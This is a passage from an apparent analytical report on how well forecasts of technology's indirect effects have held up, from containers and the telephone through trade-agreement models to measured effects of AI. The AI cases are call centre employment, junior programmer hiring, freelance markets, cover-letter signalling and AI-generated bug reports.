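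One likely reason is that a forecast of a technology's effect can fail in more ways than a forecast of its success. If a technology has a 50% chance of succeeding, and a 60% chance of causing a particular effect if it succeeds, a forecast of both has a 30% chance of being right. The machinist's job loss depended on many more steps, including decisions by shipping lines, department stores, foreign manufacturers and governments.

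Wise also found that general technical expertise helped only slightly and expertise in the particular subject did not help at all. The history of the container fits this finding. Malcom McLean understood the container better than almost anyone, yet he bought fast ships with high fuel consumption just before the 1973 oil crisis and slow, economical ones just before fuel became cheaper.

Forecasters have done better in some fields than others. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each prediction on a five-point scale. By their average ratings, about 45% had come true by 2000. The figure was about 80% in computing and communications and below about 50% in every other field.

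Albright's explanation is that computers and communications equipment were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend those trends. Albright views extrapolation more favourably than Bell does, but both can be right. The cost of computing kept falling for the rest of the century, whereas the trends in New York's economy depended on conditions that the container, the highways and tax policy were changing. A forecaster who applied Albright's rule to shipping in 1966 would have had little data to extrapolate from, because foreign container services had only just begun and ocean freight rates were not falling steadily.

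Kahn and Wiener's successful forecasts were also mostly about what machines would do. "Pervasive business use of computers" was one of the four best-rated forecasts, but it leaves out which clerks would lose their jobs or which towns would gain call centres. Judging by Wise's results, forecasts of such effects would probably have done worse.

### What telephone and cable forecasters got right

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected early predictions of the telephone's social effects and examined who had been right and how they had reached their conclusions. The most successful forecasters tended to combine technical knowledge with an analysis of who would pay for the service. In 1878, for example, when most telephones connected just two places, Alexander Graham Bell described to investors a network of wires that would connect homes, shops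 and factories through a central office.

Bell and his colleagues could also build what they predicted, which makes their record look better than foresight alone would have made it. The same is true of the Port Authority, which forecast that containers would come to New Jersey while it was building terminals for them there. An assessor can therefore learn a lot from developers' plans about how a technology will affect its users, but much less about how it will affect people the developers have never thought about.

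William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee in 1879 that Britain had less need of the telephone than America because it had plenty of messenger boys. His forecast is a well-known mistake. The comparison of costs was sensible at the time, but Preece treated the telephone as a replacement for an existing service and left out the calls people would make only once calling was easy. Forecasters of container traffic made a similar mistake when they counted only the cargo that ships already carried.

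The telephone also had effects in opposite directions. It helped companies put thousands of office workers in a skyscraper, because they no longer needed messengers to carry every note up and down. It also let companies move factories to the suburbs and keep in touch with them from the city. A forecaster who predicted only one of these changes would have been right, but would have misled anyone who took it for the whole effect. Coase faced the same problem of opposing effects when he asked whether the telephone would make firms larger or smaller.

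Coates and Finn (1979), in *A Retrospective Technology Assessment*, applied the same kind of inquiry to the Atlantic telegraph cable of 1866. Forecasts about the Atlantic cables illustrate how prediction gets harder as more steps separate a technology from its effect. The New York Evening Post's correct prediction about cotton prices took one step of reasoning, because merchants already knew that late news kept prices in New York and Liverpool apart. When an earlier cable briefly worked in 1858, enthusiasts predicted that it would end hostility between nations. For that to happen, governments and peoples would have had to behave differently once they had faster news, and there was little evidence that they would.

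### Whether anyone could have recognised the right forecast

Someone who knows what happened can easily find a correct forecast in an archive. People who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. People he had told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than the other participants did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

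A fairer test is whether readers at the time could have told the good forecasts from the bad ones. Kahn and Wiener's list suggests that this was difficult. It included failed forecasts such as months of human hibernation alongside successful ones such as direct satellite broadcasts to homes. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that this seems hugely overconfident for a list that was about 45% right. He adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought each innovation was, so some of the successes may have been obvious to everyone.

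Albright's rule about falling costs would have helped a reader pick out the better forecasts, but he derived it after seeing which ones had succeeded. To test whether it works in general, someone would have to apply it to new predictions before their outcomes were known.

Shipping investors had a strong reason to forecast correctly, but they were also unsure. The British shipping group P&O belonged to a consortium that ordered six large container ships in early 1967. That year P&O also took delivery of three of the most advanced conventional cargo ships, according to maritimes.gr's *Fifty years ago and today in world shipping* (2017). Such ships often turned out to be poor investments. The Port Authority had only recently changed its mind. In the early 1960s its planners had found little evidence that container traffic in foreign trade would do more than grow slowly, although the agency was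 already running container terminals.

Some predictions were easier to trust because readers could check them. A reader in 1967 could test the claim that containers would leave many piers idle, because it followed from the capacity of a berth and the amount of cargo. The reader could also examine the comparison behind the claim that ships would grow like tankers. But nobody could have confirmed, by studying ships or piers, a prediction that Manhattan's blouse makers would lose their customers to Malaysia. They would have needed to know the costs of a foreign workshop and have some idea of what department stores and governments would do.

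Doubts about containers persisted even after a few years of success. By 1973 containers carried most of the British trade that suited them, and the consortium that P&O had joined made almost £18 million in the year to September 1973. Yet in 1974 Commercial Motor's *Distribution trends* reported that many users had long doubted the overall benefits, and that promoters had perhaps oversold the idea.

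## Economic models run in advance and checked afterwards

Chinitz knew that New York's clothing workshops spent little on freight, but he did not ask how much their foreign competitors might save. A formal economic model makes that omission harder, because the modeller has to enter costs for every supplier in the market. Economists have used such models mostly to forecast the effects of trade agreements, which, like the container, make it cheaper to sell across borders. In a few cases, someone has later checked the forecasts.

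### How the models trace an effect

The oldest tool is the input-output table, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. It records how much each industry buys from every other. Suppose each dollar of clothing requires 30 cents of cloth, and each dollar of cloth requires 20 cents of chemicals. If shops cancel $100 of clothing orders, weavers lose $30 of sales and chemical companies lose $6, so total sales fall by $136. With figures for jobs per dollar of sales, an assessor can estimate how many people will lose work at companies that never dealt with the shops.

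An input-output table shows an industry's suppliers and customers but not its competitors. An assessor using one in 1956 would have started with the shipping lines and moved on to the rope works and ship chandlers. Clothing workshops would have ranked near the bottom because they bought so little freight. The calculation also holds prices fixed and assumes that every business keeps buying the same things in the same proportions, so it can't show a department store switching to a cheaper supplier.

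General-equilibrium models allow for such switching. The modeller starts with an input-output table, trade and tariff figures, and elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers respond to prices. She then chooses the remaining numbers so that the model reproduces a recent year exactly, which economists call calibration. Finally, she changes one cost, such as a tariff, and a computer finds the prices and wages at which supply again equals demand in every market. Many of these models compare only a starting point with an end point, so they don't predict when the effects will occur. They also often assume that everyone who loses a job finds another.

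Quantitative spatial models, such as Ducruet and colleagues' model of port cities, do the same for many places at once. The modeller needs wages and population for each place and the cost of transport between every pair of places. From these she works out how productive each place must be to explain its present size, and she usually holds most of that productivity fixed when she changes a transport cost. In a version with several industries, a town that makes no clothes before the change will therefore usually make none after it.

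In an agent-based simulation, the programmer creates many simulated people and firms, gives each one rules of behaviour and lets them react to one another. Markets do not have to balance, so the simulation can include unemployment and delay. *Position* (Lee, 2026), a review of ways to predict AI's effects on work, describes a simulation of 8.4 million New Yorkers. Its creators used language models to simulate who would take part in the labour force, then checked the totals against census and labour statistics.

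The weak point of these simulations is the rules their agents follow. If the rules never have a buyer consider foreign suppliers, that buyer will never order from one. Lee warns that agents built on language models may reflect the quirks of the language model instead of the population. Such agents are also hard to test on history, because a language model's training text includes accounts of what the container did. A correct "forecast" from 1956 would therefore be very weak evidence that the agents can predict.

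### The forecasts for NAFTA

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico took effect in 1994. In 1992, economists presented forecasts of its effects at a conference of the US International Trade Commission. *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe, 2003) compared three of the most prominent models with what happened and concluded that the models "drastically underestimated" the effect on trade.

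Shikher, in *Predicting the Effects of NAFTA*, made a similar comparison over a longer period. It covers one model by Roland-Holst, Reinert and Shiells, which had two versions, and another by Brown, Deardorff and Stern. The figures are changes in each country's total trade relative to its national income:

| | Roland-Holst and colleagues | Brown and colleagues | Actual change, 1989–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
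| Mexican exports | 11% to 14% | 51% | 120% |
| Mexican imports | 12% to 14% | 34% | 64% |
| Canadian exports | 17% to 26% | 4% | 67% |
| US exports | 6% to 8% | 3% | 39% |
| US imports | 8% to 10% | 2% | 46% |

Every forecast had the right sign but was much too small. Brown and colleagues were right that Mexico's trade would change most. Some of the gap is not the modellers' fault, because the last column includes everything else that affected trade over 19 years, such as the collapse of the Mexican peso in 1994. The Economist, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Can macromodels and simulations be trusted?* (2006), also noted that the models had underestimated trade flows but not necessarily jobs.

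The forecasts for particular industries were worse. In *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, Kehoe examined a model he had worked on with Horacio Sobarzo, which covered Mexico's imports from its two partners in 21 industries. The model predicted that imports would fall relative to Mexico's income in nine of them. By 2009 they had fallen in only one, petroleum. Tobacco imports, which the model predicted would fall by 12%, rose by 576%. The model got the direction of change right in 13 industries, while a guess that imports would rise in every industry would have been right in 20.

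Economists summarise such comparisons with a correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts match the pattern across industries perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it. For Sobarzo's model it was −0.12. Kehoe said that the correlations for the models at the 1992 conference "average about zero". *Trade and Jobs* describes an analysis of another trade agreement for which the models gave conflicting forecasts of which industries would gain and which would lose.

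### Goods that nobody traded yet

Much of the trouble with industries came from calibration. These models treated each country's version of a product as a different good, and inferred how much buyers liked it from how much they already bought. Before any adjustment of wages and prices, the effect of a cheaper link is roughly:

new trade = old trade × (new cost / old cost)^(−elasticity)

If the elasticity is 5 and the delivered cost falls by 20%, trade is multiplied by 0.8^(−5), or about 3.05. Because the model multiplies existing trade, a flow that starts at 0 stays at 0 however far the cost falls. Cars made up less than 1% of Mexico's exports to Canada before NAFTA, so a model calibrated to those years could not produce the surge that followed.

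The same formula would have given a misleading forecast for New York's blouses. In the earlier hypothetical, containers cut the delivered cost of a foreign blouse from $4.20 to $3.80 and that of a New York blouse from $4.00 to $3.95. If foreign blouses start with 1% of the market and the elasticity is again 5, their predicted share rises to only about 1.5%, even though they now cost less than New York blouses. Using the formula here amounts to assuming that shoppers dislike foreign blouses, but the stores may not have looked for a foreign supplier yet.

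Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl (2013), in *Using the New Products Margin to Predict the Industry-Level Impact*, turned this weakness into a forecasting rule. They sorted 1,836 products by how much two countries traded in them and labelled the bottom group, which together made up 10% of trade, "least traded". For Canada's exports to Mexico, that group contained about 1,326 products, while just six products made up the top 10%. They then predicted that an industry's trade would grow faster if more of it consisted of least-traded products:

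growth = α + β × share of least-traded products

The correlation between predicted and actual growth was 0.47 for Mexico's imports from the United States and Canada, and averaged a modest 0.39 across all six directions of trade between the three countries. Only the ranking is a fair test, because Kehoe and colleagues set α and β after they knew the outcome. The rule works for industries but not for individual products. Scissors and wrenches were both least-traded products in the metal goods industry, but Mexico's imports of scissors rose by 175% while its imports of wrenches fell slightly.

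New products explain less of the models' error in predicting total trade. Kehoe and Kim Ruhl found that new products accounted for only 10% of the growth in trade among the NAFTA countries, and 26% of the growth in American trade with Chile, China and Korea after agreements with those countries. Most of the growth the models missed therefore came from goods the countries already traded.

Shikher attributes that part to elasticities that were too low. Brown and colleagues used a figure of about 3, while his newer model uses 8.28. In the formula above, a 20% fall in cost roughly doubles trade at the lower figure and multiplies it by more than six at the higher one. Starting from 1989 data, the newer model predicted that Mexico's exports would rise by 130%, close to the actual 120%. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes across industries, compared with 0.31 for Brown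 and colleagues' predictions.

Shikher reran his model with an elasticity of 3. The average predicted change fell from 43% to 10%, but the correlation fell only to 0.87. It fell further, to 0.74, when he also used the older model's treatment of tariffs and its figures for other trade barriers. The elasticity therefore mainly determined the size of the forecast, and good data about barriers mattered more for ranking the industries.

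Shikher built this model after the outcome was known, using estimates of barriers that nobody had in 1992. It also failed for trade between Canada and Mexico, where its correlations were negative in both directions, although that trade was only about 1% of the total. Kehoe doubts that models of this type, as economists currently build them, will forecast much better than the old ones.

Even a good model can give a bad forecast if something other than the policy affects the economy at the same time. In the slides for his talk *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform* (2014), Kehoe describes a model of Spain's tax reform and entry into the European Community in 1986. With the policy changes alone, its predictions for consumer prices had a correlation of −0.08 with the outcome. After economists added that year's other shocks, including cheaper oil, the correlation rose to 0.94.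 Someone using the model in 1985 could not have known the next year's oil price.

### China's entry into the WTO

In December 1998 the US Trade Representative asked the US International Trade Commission what would happen if China joined the World Trade Organization. The Commission's *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (1999) used a general-equilibrium model to estimate the effect of the tariff cuts China offered in April 1999. Pierce and Schott's study of the 2000 change in US trade law provides a later figure for comparison.

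| | Commission's estimate of the effect | What happened, from all causes |
|---|---|---|
| US imports from China | 6.9% higher | From $81 billion in 1999 to about $321 billion in 2007 |
| US clothing industry | Output 1.2% lower | More than half of its jobs lost between 2000 and 2007 |
| US workers | Wages changed by less than 0.05% | Factory employment fell 18% between March 2001 and March 2007 |

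The table's columns measure different things. The Commission estimated how the economy of 1998 would have differed with lower Chinese tariffs and everything else unchanged. It did not try to forecast China's growth, and it modelled the end of American quotas on Chinese clothes separately. The table therefore can't show how wrong the 6.9% estimate was, but it does show how little an official or a machinist could have learned from it about the years ahead.

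Pierce and Schott's result points to a more specific gap in the Commission's model. The Commission reasoned that the United States would not have to change its own trade policy, apart from the clothing and textile quotas, so the model included no American tariff cut. But until 2000 Congress could have raised tariffs on Chinese goods in any year, from about 4% on average to more than 30%. Removing that threat did not change the actual tariffs, but it gave companies a reason to build factories and sign long contracts in China. Pierce and Schott found that an industry facing a large threatened increase (at the 75th percentile) lost about 8% more of its jobs than one facing a small threatened increase (at the 25th).

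The Commission knew that its model left out most of China's non-tariff barriers, such as import licences, because it could not quantify them. When it modelled removing some non-tariff barriers, on 25 products that made up 30% of China's imports, along with half of China's tariffs, the estimated effect on the US economy roughly doubled.

It was more accurate about which industries were at risk. It projected the largest losses in footwear and leather, followed by clothing and light manufactures. But it projected that electronics output would fall by only 0.1%, and American employment in computers and electronics fell by about 30% between 2000 and 2007, partly because the dot-com boom ended.

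Readers could also use simple arithmetic to get useful forecasts from the estimate. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that criticised the deal, pointed out that exports to China would grow by 10.1% from only $13 billion, while imports would grow by 6.9% from $81 billion. Exports would rise by $1.3 billion and imports by $5.6 billion, so the trade deficit with China would widen. The deficit did widen, and had reached $162 billion by 2004.

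### Office work that was expected to move abroad

Around the same time, cheap communication led economists to ask whether office jobs would follow factory jobs overseas. In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), Alan Blinder sorted more than 800 occupations by whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States and, if not, whether she had to be near her colleagues. He classed programming as highly offshorable because it could be done anywhere, unlike child care, which has to be done where the children are. He estimated that 22% to 29% of American jobs were offshorable or would be within a decade or two, but did not say how many would actually leave.

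Adam Ozimek checked the list twelve years later in *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019). Of 26 highly offshorable occupations, 15 had gained jobs and 11 had lost them, and the 26 together had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs. The next group, which Blinder had called "offshorable", had gained more than 1.5 million. Blinder's scores did predict working from home. Ozimek worked for Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, which had an interest in that conclusion, but the job counts are easy to check.

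Blinder seems to have correctly identified the jobs for which distance was becoming less important. This change allowed an employer in New York to hire someone in India, but it also allowed her to let existing staff work from Ohio. As in the theoretical models, a cheaper link let work move but did not determine where it would go.

### Sign, ranking, size and timing

It is fairly easy to predict whether a tariff cut will raise or lower trade, because cheaper trade nearly always means more trade, but the direction is harder to predict for a technology. VoxEU's *Trade effects of 3D printing (that you didn't hear about)* reports that trade in hearing aids rose by roughly 60% after their makers adopted 3D printing, because they became cheaper to produce. Many people had expected 3D printing to reduce trade, since companies could print goods near their customers. *3D printing and international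 trade* also found that countries importing more 3D printers tended to export more of the goods that such printers can make, although that is only an association.

General-equilibrium forecasts for digital technology already exist. Bekkers, Koopman and Teh modelled the effects of AI, robots, 3D printing and e-commerce on trade. According to Just Style's *Digital technology set to transform global trade*, the WTO projected in 2018 that digital technologies would make world trade grow by an additional 2 percentage points a year until 2030. Total trade figures can't confirm or refute this projection, because nobody can observe what trade would have been without the technologies.

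| Forecast | Sign | Ranking | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAFTA models | Right for total trade, often wrong for single industries | Little better than chance | Much too small | None given |
| Commission on China's tariffs | Right for imports, clothing and footwear | Partly right | Omitted the removal of the tariff threat | None given |
| Blinder's offshorable jobs, read as a forecast of losses | Wrong for most of the listed jobs | Poor for job losses, useful for remote work | Much too large | Not within 12 years |
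| 3D printing and trade | Wrong for hearing aids | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Models have been most reliable at predicting whether the overall effect would be positive or negative, at least for trade agreements. Their rankings have been poor, but Kehoe and Shikher both found ways to improve them with data that an assessor could collect in advance. Their estimates of size have been too high or too low by large factors. Most of the models gave no timing, so they would have been little help to a city deciding when to start retraining its workers.

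### Forecasts for AI

For AI, researchers have mostly used exposure indices like Blinder's. They list the tasks in an occupation and estimate how many an AI system could do or speed up. If a bookkeeper has 20 tasks and AI could greatly speed up 12 of them, her exposure is 60%. Lee stresses that such scores measure what AI could do, while jobs also depend on whether employers adopt it and how they reorganise the work. The scores also depend heavily on the method. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation. Melanie Arntz and colleagues, who allowed for people with the same job title doing different tasks, put the figure at 9%.

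In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, with no such fall among experienced workers in the same occupations. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1% two years after chatbots arrived. Exposure may therefore help show where to look for early effects, but it has been a poor guide to total job losses. Both studies end in the first few years of a technology that has since become much more capable.

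Lee proposes that researchers treat predicting AI's effects on work as a shared scientific problem. They would combine surveys, job advertisements and usage records to better measure how people use AI, and test AI systems on whole sequences of work instead of single tasks. Teams would then compete to forecast outcomes such as employment and wages by occupation, using the same data and rules, and organisers would score the forecasts as the results came in.

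Lee suggests scoring rules that penalise misplaced confidence, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A lower score is better. Suppose one team gives a 30% chance that an occupation will lose a tenth of its jobs within five years, and another gives 90%. If the jobs are lost, the first team scores 0.49 and the second 0.01. If they aren't, the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.81.

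Such a contest could cover the indirect effects that exposure indices miss if organisers required forecasts for every occupation, including those with low exposure. A team that ignored the equivalent of the garment worker would lose points when her job disappeared. But the scores could be misleading for years. In 1965, nine years after the *Ideal-X* sailed, the top score on foreign trade would have gone to a team that had predicted no effect from the container.

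Panels of forecasters can give dates, which most models do not. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when they expect AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates are for what AI will be able to do. A furniture maker in Brazil could lose her customers to a Polish competitor who uses translation software long before then, and a forecast of that loss would have to start from her market rather than from the software's abilities.

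## What has been observed of AI outside the sectors that use it

Most forecasts about AI can't be scored for years, but researchers have already measured some of its effects on people outside the companies that use it. These effects arise in several ways. In substitution, a company uses AI to do work it used to buy from someone else. In relocation, the work still needs people, but AI makes it worthwhile to hire them somewhere else. In congestion, AI produces more material than people can deal with. AI can also weaken a signal, which is evidence that people trusted because it took effort to produce, and it can strain a shared resource such as an electricity grid.

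### Two counts of call centre workers

Some of the best data are on outsourced office work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts global call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the eight most recent show lower employment than a year earlier.

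The decline started in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Since then it has stalled or fallen, while other office work has kept growing. Only 10.8% of the call centre workers who changed jobs in these countries moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

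In the Philippines, however, which employs the most call centre workers, the number of full-time staff rose from 1.62 million in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, according to an industry association's count reported in Quiambao (2026), *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*. The association expects about 1.73 million in 2026.

The two counts measure different things. Revelio builds its data largely from online professional profiles, so it can classify people by job but may miss workers who have no profile or update theirs late. The Philippine association counts everyone in contact centre and business process companies, including those who don't take calls. A broader count covers the whole outsourcing industry, including software. SunStar's *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026* reports that this industry added about 80,000 jobs in 2025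 and reached 1.9 million. Writers sometimes confuse the two Philippine figures. *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives Philippine call centre employment as 2 million, which matches the figure for the whole industry.

The global and Philippine trends are also compatible. Suppose rich countries have 100 call centre workers and poorer countries have 50. If rich countries cut 15 jobs and poorer countries add 7, the total falls from 150 to 142, or 5.3%, while employment in the poorer countries grows by 14%. This can't be the full explanation, because Revelio found that growth had stopped in middle-income countries as a group. The Philippines may be gaining at the expense of its neighbours. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines weaponizes GenAI to snatch market share from India's BPOs* (2026) makes that claim in its headline and also reports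 growing demand from smaller foreign companies.

Neither count separates direct effects from indirect ones. TP, a global call centre operator, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. If any of its agents lose their jobs to the company's own AI, the effect is direct. The effect is indirect if an American phone company installs a chatbot and cancels its contract with a call centre in Cebu, because the agents there lose their jobs to a system that neither they nor their employer uses.

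### Why the Philippines is still hiring

One explanation is that AI's effects on jobs are delayed. The World Bank found that two-thirds of Philippine companies exporting digital services were implementing AI, but only about a quarter had seen the structure of their jobs change, according to *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (Manila Bulletin, 2025). *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the outsourcing industry cut its forecast for employment in 2028 to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million. The industry could therefore employ fewer people in 2028 than it did in 2025.

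The old forecast, made in 2022, was 2.5 million. The economist JC Punongbayan calculates in his Straits Times column *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that reaching it from 2025 would have required growth of about 9.6% a year. The top of the new range requires about 4%, close to the actual rate in 2025. The cut therefore seems partly to correct an unrealistic target.

*The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) points out that the industry's revenue is growing faster than its employment, which could be a sign of automation. But the gap between the two growth rates was 1 percentage point in 2023 and 0.6 points in 2025. It widens clearly only in the forecast for 2026, when revenue is expected to grow by 5.3% and jobs by 3.6%.

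Ammachchi's evidence of hidden job losses is more worrying. Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status", without work, for up to six months before formally dismissing them. The American company TTEC has allegedly put at least 1,500 call centre workers on floating status. If the industry still counts such people as staff, its figures will show job losses late.

Another explanation is that cheaper service raises demand. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, argues that companies are buying more call centre work because AI has made it cheaper. Whether this creates jobs depends on how strongly buyers respond. The Straits Times cites a study in which an AI assistant helped agents resolve 15% more problems an hour. If wages are the only cost and clients receive the whole saving, then:

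new staff = old staff × 1.15^(elasticity − 1)

The industry needs about 7% fewer people if the elasticity is 0.5 and about 7% more if it is 1.5. Slok infers the extra demand from employment figures, so he has not shown that the number of calls is rising. The formula also assumes that every call still needs an agent. When AI resolves calls alone, cheaper service can bring in more calls without creating work for anyone.

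Slok also relies on the Philippines' national unemployment rate, which fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026, according to Rogelberg's updated article. This is weak evidence, because the pandemic had raised unemployment in 2021 and contact centres employ only about 3% of the country's labour force. If a tenth of their staff lost their jobs and found nothing else, the unemployment rate would rise by 0.3 percentage points. Human Resources Online's *Employment in the Philippines rose to 48.89mn in April 2026* reports that the rate was slightly higher that month than a year earlier, but that rise cannot be attributed to contact centres either.

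AI may also be making offshore staff more useful. The economist Emma Harrington told Rogelberg that companies can trade labour across countries more easily when language is less of an obstacle, and she compared this to machine translation on eBay. If she is right, clients should be moving work from their own countries to the Philippines, which would fit a global decline that began in rich countries. But a comment on *Where will call center workers go* points out that offshoring was already reducing American customer service jobs before 2022, so the pattern might have appeared without AI.

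Delay has the most support of the three explanations, because call centre jobs have stopped keeping pace with other office jobs in the same countries. The other two could still be true of the Philippines. To distinguish between the three, an economist would need clients' records of how many calls came in and whether AI, domestic staff or offshore staff answered them. Clients may also already be postponing expansion because the US Congress and the Federal Communications Commission are considering measures to discourage offshore call centres.

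### Programmers and freelancers

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) tested more directly whether AI moves programming work abroad. It studied large multinational companies that could buy GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. Companies review their software contracts on dates fixed in advance, so the study could compare companies that happened to have an early review in 2023 with those that had a later one.

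A year after the review, technical hiring was about 6% lower in India and 3% lower in the companies' home countries. Neither figure is statistically different from zero, so the study found no evidence that Copilot moved jobs to India. But it couldn't rule out a large shift in either direction, because the data for India are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to a 36% rise.

The effect on beginners was much clearer. Adopting Copilot reduced a company's hiring of junior software engineers by about 40%, with no detectable fall for experienced ones. Hiring of accountants did not fall, which makes a general hiring freeze an unlikely explanation. Layoff counts don't include graduates who would have got those junior jobs. Some may have found work at other companies, which the study did not measure. Technical hiring at the companies fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, and the study attributes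 between 10% and 51% of that fall to Copilot, depending on the assumptions.

For freelancers, the evidence of losses abroad is stronger. Betai and Chen (2026), in *Automation without Borders*, used records from an online marketplace where 91% of transactions cross borders. They had a language model rate each of more than 2,700 skills for exposure, meaning how well AI could perform the tasks behind it, then compared demand for those skills before and after ChatGPT's release. At average exposure, contracts going to developing countries fell by 34%. They found no effect in developed countries.

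The 34% is relative to a skill that AI can't perform at all, but the list includes no such skill. The lowest-rated skills include flash mobs, MySpace and Google Wave, for which there was probably little demand left to lose. The estimate therefore relies on extrapolation, much like Donaldson and Hornbeck's estimate for an America without railways. Betai and Chen's presentation also gives two figures for the fall in the value of contracts, 43% and 53%. The coefficient behind them implies about 41%, so the lower figure is more credible.

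The losses were uneven. The number of active workers fell by 35%. Those who stayed had 37% fewer contracts, but the average contract was worth 41% more, and their total earnings did not clearly change. The top 1% of workers increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points.

Freelancers can also be both users of AI and outsiders. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh who use AI in their own work, cites an earlier finding that job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to posts for more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. A writer in Dhaka may finish each order faster with AI but receive fewer orders because her clients use it too.

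### Job applications and admissions essays

A letter tailored to a particular job signals to an employer that the applicant has read the advertisement and thinks she suits it, because less suitable applicants find it harder, or less worthwhile, to write one. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the marketplace Freelancer.com, where workers send a price and a short letter. Before language models became common, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting her price by $26, when most prices were between $30 and $250. Once the models were common, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job.

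In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave paying members a tool that writes a tailored cover letter with one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analysed more than 5 million applications from that year. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool. Some of those workers may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers couldn't tell who had used AI, so letters that workers wrote themselves would have lost some of their value too. This loss is close to the harm that Shahidi and colleagues described for job applicants.

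Employers began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, which reflect their past jobs on the site. This could favour established workers over newcomers. The scores may also be a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in workers' ability.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters carry no information. Their model predicted that employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages after the tool's launch, but who gets hired could still have changed. Both studies use the same website, where most jobs are short, so the effects on ordinary employment could be different.

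AI does not always make applications less useful. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) cites research in which applicants' use of AI sometimes made screening more accurate and sometimes less accurate. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites a study in which an older kind of writing software increased hiring by making résumés clearer.

Readers who recognise AI writing can also shift the burden back to its users. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. In 2025 most applicants submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, although the programme prohibited it. The writing improved, but the programme admitted these applicants less often than comparable applicants who did not use AI. In an experiment, admissions officers often recognised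 AI writing and gave lower ratings to essays they believed AI had written. They were sometimes wrong, so an applicant who wrote her own essay could still receive a lower rating if a reader suspected her of using AI.

### Software maintainers, websites and electricity customers

Extra applications also take up employers' time. LinkedIn reported a 45% rise in applications in 2025, and Cui and colleagues note that this rise is widely believed to be largely due to AI. Volunteers who maintain free software have a similar problem with reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data transfer program curl, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless AI-generated text. Only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability.

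Curl stopped paying rewards for security reports in January 2026. People were already sending poor reports in the hope of a reward before AI, and AI made the problem worse. In 2025 Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, also received a long list of AI-assisted findings that led to about 50 corrections. Better tools do not necessarily reduce the workload, because a genuine flaw usually takes longer to fix than a false report takes to reject.

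Websites can lose visitors when AI answers questions using their text. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The comparison may overstate the effect, because Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short answer can settle.

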